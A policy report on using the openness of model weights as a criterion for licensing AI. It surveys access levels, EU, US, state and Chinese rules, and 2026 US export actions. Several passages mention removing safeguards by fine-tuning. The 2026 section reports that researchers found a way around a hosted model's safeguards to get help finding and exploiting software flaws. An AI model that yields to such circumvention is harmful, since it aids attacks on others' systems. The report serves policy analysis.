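# Openness of Model Weights as a Criterion for Licensing AI

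## What a developer can share, and what a license would decide

A licensing regime for artificial intelligence (AI) would require a developer to get a regulator's permission before training or releasing certain models. Several proposals identify those models by the amount of computation used to train them. A regulator could also consider openness, meaning how much of a model the developer shares, with whom, on what conditions, and whether the developer can later take it back. Some companies let the public use a model only through the company's own servers, while others publish the model as files that anyone can download, copy and alter.

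### The parts of an AI system

A modern AI model is a large mathematical function that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. The architecture is the form of that function, and the weights are the numbers in it, often many billions. Training code runs on specialised chips, feeds data through the architecture and adjusts the weights until the model predicts the data well. Separate inference code then runs the finished model for its users. In this debate, "algorithms" means the design of the architecture and the method for training it.

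*Untangling AI Openness* (Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, 2026) divides an AI system into eight components: computing hardware, data, source code, weights, system prompts (standing instructions the operator adds to each user's request), operational controls and records such as filters and logs, the application that users see, and human labor. A developer can open each one separately, fully or partly. Anthropic publishes the system prompts of its Claude models but keeps the weights private. Mistral let anyone download the weights of its Mistral 7B model but declined to describe the training data, citing competition. Calling either model simply "open" or "closed" would leave out most of what an outsider can and cannot do with it.

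A license aimed at dangerous uses has good reason to start with the weights, even though Nobel and colleagues seem right to fault openness policy in general for looking almost only at them. Leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, and whoever receives the weights pays none of that. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal to regulate AI modeled on aircraft certification, treats possession of the weights as equivalent to having trained the model. Because running a model costs far less than training one, many more people can afford to misuse a powerful model than can afford to make it. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) put this point at the center of their case for oversight in *Frontier AI Regulation*.

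The largest open models still take substantial hardware and expertise to run, so Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, expect well-resourced actors to account for most of the misuse risk at the frontier. *Beyond Release* (2025) argues more generally that what people can do with a model depends on their resources and how usable the model is, as well as on what the developer has made available. A simple chat window can let a malicious person with few computer skills use even a closed model.

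The other components give a recipient less, or give it more slowly. Someone who has only the algorithms and training code knows how to build the model but must still find the chips and data and pay for the training run. That takes time, but Anderljung and colleagues observe that other groups commonly match or improve on newly announced results within one to two years. For example, DeepMind announced AlphaFold 2, a model that predicts the shapes of proteins, in November 2020, and an outside group released a comparable open model in November 2022. Training data alone is not a working model, but it lets researchers check what a model learned from, and nobody can reproduce a model exactly without it.

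Hosted access means using a model on the developer's servers, through an app or a programming interface (API) that lets other software send it requests. The user receives the model's answers but not its weights. Some of the model's ability can still be copied from those answers. In 2023, Stanford researchers used sample answers from an OpenAI model to train Meta's LLaMA to imitate it for less than $600, although later work suggests that models trained this way fall short of the original.

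*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) groups what a developer might share by whether it gives access to the model itself, helps outsiders analyse risk (such as documentation, training data and test results), or helps them replicate the model (such as training code and configuration settings). The groups overlap, since training data serves both analysis and replication. The grouping is still useful to a regulator who wants outside scrutiny without wide distribution of the model, because a developer can publish test results and documentation while withholding the weights.

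### What "open-weight" and "open-source" mean

Tse and colleagues define an open-weight model as one whose parameters (another word for weights) the public can download. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) defines the term more strictly, requiring the complete weights, the tokenizer (the component that cuts text into the units a model reads), a full account of the architecture, and enough code to run the model on any input. Scientists need all of these, but a regulator is probably better off with the looser definition. Under the stricter one, a developer could publish the weights, leave out a piece of code that outsiders can write themselves, and fall outside the rule.

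Calling a model "open-source" claims more than that its weights are available. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, issued a definition for AI that covers the weights, the architecture, the code and "sufficiently detailed data information". It does not require the complete training data, a concession that *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026) reports is still contested. Most models that the press calls open-source do not meet even this definition. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) objects that the label overstates how transparent these models are, because the releases often lack the training data or the full code. Meta's Llama models are the usual example. Their weights can be downloaded, but Meta attaches restrictive terms and does not publish the training code.

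Both definitions concern what a developer shares, which is a separate matter from the obstacles to obtaining it. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) releases the weights and code and identifies every dataset used, all of them public. Judged by its components, the model is about as open as models get. Yet users must get the weights through a gated download that records their assent to an acceptable-use policy. Solaiman's scheme has no category for this combination, since it defines fully open systems as ones that nobody can gate. A licensing rule would do better to treat components and gates separately.

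### The levels of access

Solaiman, who works at the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, proposed the gradient of release that most later writing builds on. It has six levels: fully closed, gradual or staged release, hosted access, access through an API or the cloud, downloadable, and fully open. More open releases are easier for outsiders to audit and study but harder to control. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) used the gradient to argue that "open or closed" is a false choice. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses a similar scale that separates using a model through an API from fine-tuning it there. Fine-tuning means training a model further, usually on a small set of examples, to change how it behaves.

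The table below lists the levels in the same order but divides them by the facts a licensing decision would depend on. From here on, "safeguard" means any measure that stops a model from helping with harmful tasks, whether the developer trains it into the weights or applies it on the server.

| Level of access | Who gets in | What they can change | What the developer can see | Can the developer withdraw access? |
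|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Staff, and outsiders the developer invites | Everything | Everything | Yes |
| Hosted access for vetted users | People or organisations that pass the developer's checks | Their own requests; more by agreement | Requests and answers, tied to a known user | Yes, user by user |
| General hosted access | Anyone who signs up, free or paid | Their own requests and the settings on offer | Requests and answers, tied to an account | Yes, for one account or for everyone |
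| Hosted fine-tuning | Customers of the developer's API | The behavior of their own version, by further training on the host's servers | Requests and answers, plus the training examples | Yes |
| Gated download | Anyone who meets the gate's condition | Everything in the weights, including safeguards | Who downloaded the model, but not what they do with it | Only from people who have not yet downloaded |
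| Unrestricted download | Anyone | Everything in the weights, including safeguards | Nothing after the download | No |

The table has no row for staged release because a developer who stages a release moves from one row to another or gradually widens access within one. OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months in 2019 and studied the risks between releases. Z.AI's GLM-5.3 is a more recent case. Staging works only while the developer controls access to what it has not yet released. In 2022, Stability AI began with hosted access to its image generator Stable Diffusion and planned to release the weights later, but someone leaked them after 12 days.

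Vetting limits who can use a model but can give those users deeper access, so the rows are not in a strict order of openness. For example, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 went to approved organisations, while the public got the more heavily safeguarded Claude Fable 5. Outside safety evaluators can get even deeper access. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) describes three levels for them, from "black-box" access, close to what an ordinary customer has, through a partial "grey-box" view to "white-box" access with comprehensive information about the model. To see these differences, a regulator would have to look at both how many people can use a model and how deep their access goes.

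By far the largest change comes between hosted fine-tuning, where the developer still runs the only copies of the model, and gated download, where other people can run their own. The requirements for a gated download are often slight. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) reports that Hugging Face users often need only agree to share a username and email address with the model's author, though some authors ask for more. Meta set a stricter requirement for its first LLaMA model in February 2023, making researchers apply for the weights, but within a week users had posted them on several websites. Solaiman calls gating an unreliable technical control over downloads but grants that it still creates some barrier to sharing.

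### Why publishing weights is irreversible

A developer can release a closed model's weights at any time but cannot recall them afterward. Tse and colleagues regard this asymmetry as a defining feature of open-weight risk management. Platforms such as GitHub and Hugging Face can take a model down, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts as a significant barrier to casual misusers, but a motivated person needs only one surviving copy on a private disk or another website. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) concludes that everything a developer does before release matters more because the release can't be undone.

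A developer that publishes weights also loses the means of responding to flaws and abuse. A host can repair the model for every user at once, watch for patterns of abuse, block the accounts behind them, and mark the model's output as AI-generated. Once the weights are published, the developer can still offer a corrected version, but users may not adopt it, and people who run the model on their own machines can leave out the marking. Under "structured access", a term that *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) credits to Shevlane, the developer keeps these powers by providing a capability through a controlled interface, which lets it enforce rules on use, monitor use, and revoke access.

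A developer that hosts its model keeps these powers only as long as no one else has the weights. A thief who copies them gains the same control as someone who downloads open weights, possibly over a more capable model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, but it warned that AI data centers may be unable to withstand the most sophisticated attackers.

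### What a license is

Regulators usually act after a breach, with fines or orders. With a license, the developer must first show that it meets the rules and may act only once the regulator agrees. Anderljung and colleagues point to air travel, power generation, drug manufacturing and banking as industries that already work this way. They would reserve licensing for AI activities that could cause large-scale harm and that other forms of regulation cannot handle. In 2023, they thought that applying it to the models of that time could impose excessive burdens.

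A government could require a license at two points. A deployment license would permit a developer to release a model widely, and would remain in force as long as the developer met set safety standards. A development license would come earlier and cover the training itself. Its conditions might include security against theft, a register of safety incidents, and a risk assessment before each new training run. The argument for the earlier license is that a model can do harm before any release. Someone may steal it, staff and hired testers may already be using it, and some developers may never intend to release it. American law has precedents for control at this stage. Experimental aircraft need a special certificate, and laboratories that hold certain dangerous pathogens must register and accept inspections.

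A development license guards against leaks of weights that the developer wants to keep private. A deployment license would also cover developers who want to publish their weights, and "sustaining" a license is harder in that case. A regulator can order a hosted model shut down if its developer stops complying. With a published model, it can punish the developer and forbid its next release, but the copies already in circulation will keep working.

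*Certified Safe* sets out a fuller version, which it calls approval regulation. Under this approach, a firm may not market a product, or in some cases develop it, until a regulator has approved it based on experiments that demonstrate its safety. The stepwise design borrows mainly from how the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies new types of aircraft.

1. A developer that plans a training run above a large computation threshold applies for a training authorization. The application sets out the model's details, a timeline, the abilities the developer expects the model to gain along the way, and the security measures in place.
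2. While training runs under monitoring, the regulator specifies line by line what the model must satisfy before deployment (the "certification basis"), and the developer plans an experiment for each requirement.
3. After training, the developer performs the experiments, and the regulator checks the results against the requirements.
4. If the model passes, the regulator issues a deployment card, which states the conditions of lawful deployment and the safety measures that must continue afterwards.

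The process could account for openness in two places. The certification basis could require that a model whose weights will be published stay safe after someone has removed its safeguards, and the deployment card could state the level of access the developer may offer. Recall is harder to reconcile with openness. *Certified Safe* proposes that the regulator be able to order a dangerous model off the market, and cites the FAA's grounding of the Boeing 737-9 MAX. A regulator can ground aircraft because it can find them. It could also recall a hosted model, but it could do little about weights that strangers have saved.

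License conditions that apply after release could in practice forbid open release without mentioning it. If a license requires every developer to monitor use and patch faults, a developer that hosts its model can comply, but one that publishes the weights cannot. Nobel and colleagues make this objection to licensing and certification schemes, and note that governments never came close to outlawing open-source software as such. The objection is a reason for regulators to decide explicitly whether to allow open release. *Certified Safe* concedes further problems that affect open and closed models alike. Nobody yet has a complete list of requirements that would establish safety, or reliable experiments to test each one, and the process could heavily burden small firms.

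Developers attach a contract to the models they share, and the industry also calls that contract a license. Apache 2.0 and MIT are common ones with few restrictions. Here, "terms of use" means the contract, and "license" means the regulator's permission. Under Meta's terms for Llama 3.1, a company with more than 700 million monthly users must ask Meta for a separate agreement, and an attached policy lists forbidden uses. These terms are between Meta and its users, with no public authority involved, and Meta can write or drop them as it likes. They are also weak protection against misuse. Developers often have limited means of enforcing them, according to *Beyond the Binary*, and a user who breaks them still has the weights.

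### What a regulator would ask

Before a regulator can weigh openness it has to know how open each model is. McKernon, Glasser and colleagues (2024), in *AI Model Registries*, propose a national database in which developers would have to enter their most advanced models before giving the public access, whether through an API or directly. They are explicit that the registry should not itself impose licensing requirements. It would collect information, and laws could build on it. On openness, each developer would answer these questions:

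- What terms of use apply, and what rights do they give the public to copy, modify, distribute and sublicense the model?
- Do users have access to the weights?
- Do users have access to the training data?
- Do users have access to the source code, or to the algorithms behind training and fine-tuning?
- Is the answer "yes" for any sub-component of the model, and if so, which?

The answers would sort models into classes. A model is closed-source if users get none of the weights, data or source code of any significant component, open-weights if they get the weights without the source code, and open-source if they get both. This definition of open-source is looser than the Open Source Initiative's, because it requires no information about training data.

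The questions are a sound start for licensing and cover components and legal rights well, but they leave a large gap. They don't cover who can get access, what checks those people pass, what the developer can observe, or whether it can cut anyone off. All four hosted and internal levels in the table above could therefore fall into the closed-source class, including both a model that only vetted laboratories may use and one that any customer may fine-tune. The questions also don't distinguish a gated download from an unrestricted one.

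The registry could also record a release of weights too late. McKernon and colleagues propose that developers register a model before its first public deployment and review the entry twice a year. A developer could register a model as closed, offer it through an API, and publish the weights some months later, and the registry might not show the change until the next review. A delay of a few months does little harm for most of what the registry records, but a licensing authority would need to know before the weights were published. It could ensure this by requiring separate permission to publish them.

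## How laws and proposed laws treat open weights

Lawmakers disagree about how to treat open weights. The European Union exempts many open-source models from some paperwork. A United States export rule of January 2025 required a license to export the weights of the most advanced closed models, but not weights that anyone could download. California and New York place the same duties on a developer whether or not it publishes its weights. Four US senators suggested in 2024 that a regulator might license only low-risk models for open release. Most of these measures do not involve licenses in the sense used here, but a licensing authority would face the same choices.

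### Rules that ask less of open models

The EU's AI Act regulates anyone who puts a "general-purpose AI model" on the European market, whether by uploading its weights to a public repository or by offering an API. The term means a model that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. Developers' main duties, set out in *Article 53*, are to keep technical documentation for regulators, give documentation to companies that build the model into their own products, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the content used for training. A developer that publishes its weights under free and open-source terms is exempt from the two documentation duties and, if it is based outside the EU, from appointing a representative there. It must still have the copyright policy and publish the training summary, since weights reveal little about the data used to train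 them.

The Act's drafters gave two reasons that apply whether or not the model is safe: open models help research and the European economy, and a developer who publishes the weights, architecture and instructions for use has already provided much of the transparency the paperwork is meant to ensure.

In July 2025 the Commission issued guidelines on who qualifies for the exemption:

- The terms of use must let anyone obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model. A research-only or non-commercial clause disqualifies it, and so does a ban on redistribution or a rule that users above a certain size must ask for a separate agreement.
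- The developer may not charge for the model. Free use for academics with fees for companies counts as charging, as does offering the model only on the developer's own website alongside paid advertisements. Optional paid support is fine.
- The developer must publish the weights, information on the architecture, and information on use, including the model's capabilities and limitations and what a company needs to build it into a product.

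Meta's terms for Llama 3.1 would fail the first condition because they require the largest companies to make a separate agreement. But the guidelines do allow some restrictions on access and use. A developer may verify its users if the checks don't discriminate unfairly, for example by country of origin. It may also forbid uses that pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights, as long as the limits are proportionate and based on objective criteria. A model with a gated download, such as Apertus, could therefore still count as open. This is a helpful precedent for licensing because a regulator could ask for identity checks without treating the model as closed.

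The United States went further with the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, issued it on January 13, 2025. Most of the framework concerned chips, but it also controlled model weights for the first time. Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access to Frontier AI* (2025), a law firm's analysis, sets out how the control on weights worked:

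1. BIS created a category of controlled technology, numbered ECCN 4E091, for the weights of closed models trained with at least 10^26 computational operations. It claimed authority even over models trained abroad, if the training used chips that fell under its controls.
2. Anyone who wanted to send such weights to any country needed a license, unless an exception applied.
3. The main exception covered companies with headquarters in the United States or 18 allied countries and territories. They could send weights to most of the world without a license if the receiving facility met set security standards. They could not send them to China, Russia or some 20 other countries.
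4. Where no exception applied, BIS would presume approval for recipients in the allied group and denial for everyone else.
5. Weights that a developer had published fell outside the control, however powerful the model.
6. Closed models less powerful than the most powerful open-weight model fell outside it too.

As a result of the fifth step, a company could send a model's weights to one customer in Singapore only if it had a license or the customer had a sufficiently secure facility. It needed neither once it had published the same weights worldwide, including in China. As a way to keep capabilities from rivals, this makes sense only if developers of the most powerful models have little desire to publish them.

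The sixth step is easier to defend, because there is little point in guarding a closed model when anyone can download a better one. But it means that a single release by a developer anywhere, including China, can free every weaker closed model from control. It also requires a way to compare models. BIS treated training computation as a reasonable proxy for performance, but a well-designed model can outperform one that took more computation to train.

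The control on weights never took effect in practice. Companies had until May 15, 2025 to comply. Shortly before then, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule, told its enforcement officials not to apply it, and promised a replacement, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025) reports. The government did require an export license for a model in June 2026, but that model was hosted.

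The lenient treatment of published weights was consistent with earlier advice to the government. In his 2023 executive order on AI, President Biden had asked the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), another Commerce Department agency, whether widely available weights required new rules. In July 2024 the NTIA recommended that the government not restrict them for the time being, but collect and evaluate evidence of the risks and be ready to act if the evidence justified it.

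The recommendation rested on a test of marginal risk, the risk that a release adds beyond what is already possible. NTIA compared open-weight models with closed models of the same kind, with other technology such as search engines and smaller AI models, and with weights that are already public. A risk would count only if it was greater in all three comparisons. NTIA added that the existence of equally unsafe systems doesn't by itself make it wise to distribute an unsafe open model.

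Although it recommended against restrictions, the NTIA report also conceded a problem with waiting for evidence. Researchers mostly study models that are already available, so proof that a model's weights should have stayed private may come only after their release. By then, monitoring can inform decisions only about later models. This seems the best argument for reviewing models before release.

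President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025. That July, his administration's AI Action Plan encouraged open-weight models but left developers to decide whether to publish them. The voluntary federal review program of 2026 also excludes downloadable models.

### Rules that apply to open and closed models alike

The EU's exemption does not cover models with "systemic risk", meaning those whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The European Commission's *Article 51* presumes that a model is in this category if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The European Commission's *Recital 104* explains that open terms and public weights are not enough to exempt such a model. (Recitals state a law's reasoning and guide its interpretation, but impose no duties.) The developer of such a model must notify the Commission, assess and reduce the risks,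 and protect the model against theft.

A developer can argue only on certain grounds that its model is an exception, and the Commission's guidelines rule out the argument that safeguards make the model safe. At this stage, a company that filters every request on its servers is therefore treated the same as one that publishes its weights. The difference matters later, when each has to show that it has dealt with the risks.

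The Commission can also decide to place a model in the category when it falls below the threshold. The Act gives seven criteria for this decision, listed in Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13 Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models*. They cover the number of parameters, the training data, the computation, the kinds of input and output, test results, reach in the European market, and the number of registered end-users. Openness is not among them. The two criteria about users may favor open models. The law presumes high reach once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access. A host can count these users from its accounts, but someone who downloads a model and runs it privately may never register with the developer. The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, has proposed a method for measuring reach, partly because some harms, such as those from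 biased output, depend on how widely people use a model rather than how advanced it is.

The omission is strange because the drafters addressed release elsewhere. The European Commission's *Recital 110* lists "release and distribution strategies" and the potential to remove guardrails among the factors that influence systemic risk. *Recital 111* adds that thresholds could take into account how a developer will place the model on the market. The Commission can amend the thresholds and add benchmarks, so it has some basis for giving openness more weight without a new law.

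The Act does treat open release as a reason to contact the regulator early. Developers must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold, which may be before training ends. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 112*, early notice is especially important for planned open-source releases, because compliance may be harder to secure after release. But developers don't have to wait for an answer before they publish, which is the biggest difference between the EU's system and licensing.

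The most detailed treatment of openness in the EU is in a voluntary code that developers of systemic-risk models can follow to demonstrate compliance. The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) commits signatories to go ahead with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable, with a margin for safeguards that fail. The safeguards must be robust enough for the planned release method, including against people who fine-tune the model to remove them. One listed option is to stage access, for example by starting with vetted API users or by not publishing the weights at first.

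The code applies the same standard to every developer, but the standard is harder to meet for those that publish their weights. They cannot rely on filters or account bans, so they must either build safeguards into the weights or show that the model is not dangerous without safeguards.

Samwald and colleagues avoid requiring anything that only a host can do. Signatories must monitor a model after release, but the suggested methods include public reporting channels and watching software repositories, known malware and online forums. A developer can use all of these without hosting the model. Publishing the weights also counts as a way to give outside evaluators access.

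Openness also reduces the code's security duties. A signatory must protect a model's weights from theft until it publishes or securely deletes them. A model is exempt from these duties if it is less capable than at least one downloadable model. This exemption resembles the floor in the American export rule but has the advantage of referring directly to capabilities. Neither rule specifies what happens when a closed model is weaker in general but stronger in one area, such as biology. A licensing authority that adopted a floor should probably compare models separately on each dangerous ability.

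The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2, 2026. It can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can require the developer to recall a model from the market. Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. *Perspectives for Open Source AI* (2026) notes that an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, moved many of the Act's other deadlines to 2027 and 2028. The amending law did not change the open-source exemption or the 10^25 threshold. *Beyond the Binary* argues that neither existing regulation nor existing safeguards can contain the risks once others can fine-tune a model.

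The guidelines also leave a gap in responsibility for modified models. Someone who modifies a model takes over the developer's duties only if the change is significant, and the suggested threshold is more than a third of the computation used to train the original model. By that measure, a person who removes a model's safeguards with a short fine-tuning run takes on none of those duties.

California's Senate Bill 1047, which the legislature passed in August 2024, would have made developers responsible for altered copies of their models. It covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million to train. Developers would have had to take reasonable care to prevent mass-casualty attacks and other "critical harms", and withhold any model that posed an unreasonable risk of them. These duties would have extended to copies that other people had fine-tuned, unless the fine-tuning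 took more than $10 million and a large amount of computation.

Critics argued that developers of open models could not comply, because no developer can foresee everything that strangers might do to its weights or be sure that a safeguard will stay in place. They said a cautious company would therefore keep its model closed. They also objected to the bill's requirement that developers be able to shut a model down completely. The bill's sponsors responded by limiting this duty to copies under the developer's control. Developers of open models could then meet it, but it no longer covered the copies that worried the sponsors most.

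Supporters fairly replied that the fine-tuning duty required reasonable care, not a guarantee, and that a developer that knows others can cheaply remove its safeguards should consider that before release. Yet the critics were right that the same words would have restricted open developers far more than hosts. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. His stated objection was that it singled out the largest and most expensive models regardless of how people used them.

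California's next attempt, Senate Bill 53, dropped developers' responsibility for altered copies of their models. Since January 2026, the law has applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers must publish a report on each new model before or when they deploy it, and those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. Making a model available for others to copy or modify counts as deployment, so releasing weights openly requires the same reports as offering the model through an API. The framework must cover the security of unreleased weights, a duty that ends when the weights are published.

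New York's RAISE Act began as a stricter bill that would have barred developers from releasing a model if it created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments that brought it close to California's law, and it takes effect in January 2027. Some differences remain, such as New York's 72-hour deadline for developers to report an incident, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. Neither state requires permission to publish weights.

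The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* finds that a proposed federal law, the Great American AI Act, closely follows the state laws on published frameworks and reports.

These laws also contain a version of the marginal-risk test that is less favorable to open models than NTIA's. The Office of Representative Trahan's *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), a House bill text from July, excludes from "catastrophic risk" any information publicly accessible in a similar form from "a source other than a foundation model", as does California's law. A developer can point to a textbook or website that contains the same material, but not to a rival's open-weight model that gives the same answer. The drafters have in effect rejected the reasoning behind the American export floor. Their version stops developers from using each open release to justify the next, but it may also count against a new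 model a risk that the public already faces.

China's binding rules depend mainly on whether someone offers a service. The 2023 measures on generative AI apply to services for the public in mainland China. Providers of services that can influence public opinion must undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms. The measures do not cover research and development that does not lead to a public service. A company that runs someone else's open-weight model as a public chatbot therefore has duties of its own. National policy promotes open-source AI. In September 2025, a Chinese standards committee published a safety framework warning that flaws in open models can spread to the products built on them, and that criminals can adapt such models. The framework is guidance and does not require a license.

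### Proposals to license open release

In April 2024, Senators Romney, Reed, Moran and King came closest to proposing a license with openness as a criterion. Their proposal would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations that were either general-purpose or intended for bioengineering, chemical engineering, cybersecurity or nuclear development. Developers would have had to notify a federal oversight body before training and get a license before release. The body would have considered only whether the model had sufficient safeguards against biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear threats.

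The *Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024), archived by AGORA, proposes tiered licenses that would determine how widely a developer could share a model. Under this proposal, "frontier models with low risk could be licensed for open-source deployment". Models with higher risks could be released to vetted customers or for limited public use.

The senators did not define "low risk", although a model might be low-risk while its safeguards work and high-risk once someone removes them. If the regulator tested a model with its safeguards in place, it could approve open release for a model that becomes dangerous within days. Testing the model with its safeguards removed would give the developer no credit for safeguards trained into the weights, even if they held up well. The proposal also left open how a model already licensed for vetted customers might move to a wider tier. Still,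 it was right to have the regulator decide how widely a developer may share each particular model.

In *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, published by Senator Jack Reed's office, the four senators described their framework as a starting point for discussion and asked for comments within a month. In December 2024, they and Senator Hassan introduced a bill based on it, the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*. The bill would have created an AI Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department, and its definition of "deploy" expressly included releasing an open-source model.

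The office would design an evaluation for the developer to run on its own model. The office would then have 90 days to review the safeguards, with a presumption of approval, according to the Office of Senator Maggie Hassan's *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*. Her summary does not mention tiers. A presumption of approval is riskier for published weights, because nobody can withdraw them. FYI's legislative tracker, *Preserving American Dominance in AI Act* (2024), lists the bill's introduction as the only action, and the bill lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025.

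A stricter bill, introduced by Senators Hawley and Blumenthal in 2025, would send advanced models to the Department of Energy for adversarial testing and prohibit their deployment unless the developer complied with the program. The prohibition would apply equally to open-source release and deployment through an API. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, the penalty would be at least $1 million a day.

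The table compares the main rules and proposals.

| Rule or proposal | Trigger | Effect of openness | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, ordinary general-purpose models | Placing the model on the EU market | Lightens duties: no technical documentation duties or EU representative | In force; fines possible since August 2026 |
| EU AI Act, systemic-risk models | Presumed above 10^25 operations, or by Commission decision | No exemption; early notice matters more | In force; fines possible since August 2026 |
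| EU Code of Practice, safety chapter | Signing the code, for systemic-risk models | Makes the safeguard standard harder to meet; ends security duties on publication | In use; voluntary |
| US diffusion rule (ECCN 4E091) | Sending out closed weights trained with at least 10^26 operations | Removes the license requirement; the best open model also sets a floor for closed ones | BIS announced its rescission in May 2025 and did not enforce it |
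| NTIA recommendation | Widely available weights of advanced models | No restriction for now; monitor the risks | Advice from July 2024; the order behind it was revoked in 2025 |
| California SB 1047 | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million | None on paper; duties for altered copies would have weighed most on open models | Vetoed in September 2024 |
| California SB 53 | Over 10^26 operations; more duties above $500 million in revenue | Same reports for open and closed; security duty covers only unreleased weights | In force since January 2026 |
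| New York RAISE Act | Advanced models of large developers | No permission needed to publish weights | Signed; takes effect in January 2027 |
| Senate framework | Over 10^26 operations, and general-purpose or intended for a listed field | Open release only for low-risk models | 2024 discussion proposal |
| Preserving American Dominance in AI Act | Over 10^26 operations, and general-purpose or designed for a listed field | Open release counts as deployment and needs review | Lapsed in January 2025 |
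| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Deploying a covered advanced model | Open release barred unless the developer complies with federal testing | Introduced in 2025; not law |
| China's 2023 generative AI measures | Offering a service to the public in mainland China | None as such; duties fall on whoever runs the service | In force since August 2023 |

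## The United States in 2026: a license for a hosted model, no review for downloadable ones

In June 2026, the United States government required a license for access to an AI model for the first time, covering two Anthropic models that the company offered only as a hosted service. In August, officials told companies that a new program for reviewing advanced models before release would exclude downloadable ones. A regulator worried mainly about irreversible releases would have put the stricter rules on downloadable models. Export law explains part of this, since it does not cover published material. It is also much easier to give orders to a company that hosts a model.

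### From voluntary review to a license

President Trump planned to sign an executive order on advanced AI on May 21 but postponed it that day because he feared parts of it would get in the way of America's lead over China. The administration had reportedly considered mandatory reviews before settling on voluntary ones, according to Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026). The draft he rejected would have given the government up to 90 days with a model before other outsiders received it. The signed version allows up to 30, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR.

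Trump signed the order on June 2. The text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets up the following process:

1. Federal agencies develop classified tests of how well models can find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems, and set a threshold. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models cross it and count as "covered frontier models".
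2. A developer may ask the government whether a model it is still building qualifies.
3. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, so that operators of critical infrastructure can use the model to strengthen their defenses before others get it.

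The order does not mention open weights. A developer that planned to publish a model's weights could have followed all four steps first. It would have had more reason to do so than a developer hosting its model, because it could not fix every user's copy after release.

Trump also stated that this part of the order did not authorize "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. A law firm's briefing, *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), cites this disclaimer in calling the American approach comparatively light-touch. But the disclaimer limits only what agencies may do under the order. The Commerce Department had separate licensing powers under export law and used them ten days later.

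On June 12, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring a license before any foreign person could use Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5. The requirement applied to foreigners in the United States and abroad, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Lawyers call this an "is informed" letter, which lets BIS, Commerce's export-control bureau, tell a single company in confidence that it needs a license, without issuing a public rule. According to press reports cited in Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, a US company had warned senior officials that researchers had found a way around the safeguards. People who used the workaround could get help finding unknown software flaws and writing code to exploit them.

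*Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) explains that Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time. The company therefore switched off both models for everyone, including Americans, so the letter had a much wider effect than its terms required. A license condition about who may use a model works only if the host already knows who its users are.

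The partial restoration two weeks later supports this. In a second letter, dated June 26, Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners and their foreign employees, along with Anthropic's foreign staff, from the requirement for Mythos 5. Anthropic said the approval covered a set of US organizations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. By approving whole organizations, the government avoided sorting individual users by nationality. The letter left the requirement for Fable 5 in place, although that model had stronger safeguards. Officials apparently trusted a short list of known users more than safeguards that someone had reportedly just bypassed, which seems reasonable.

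On the same day, another developer announced that, at the government's request, it was releasing its new models first to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. Mayer Brown does not name the developer, but it was probably OpenAI, since Graylin and Rosenwasser report that the administration had extended its restrictions to OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

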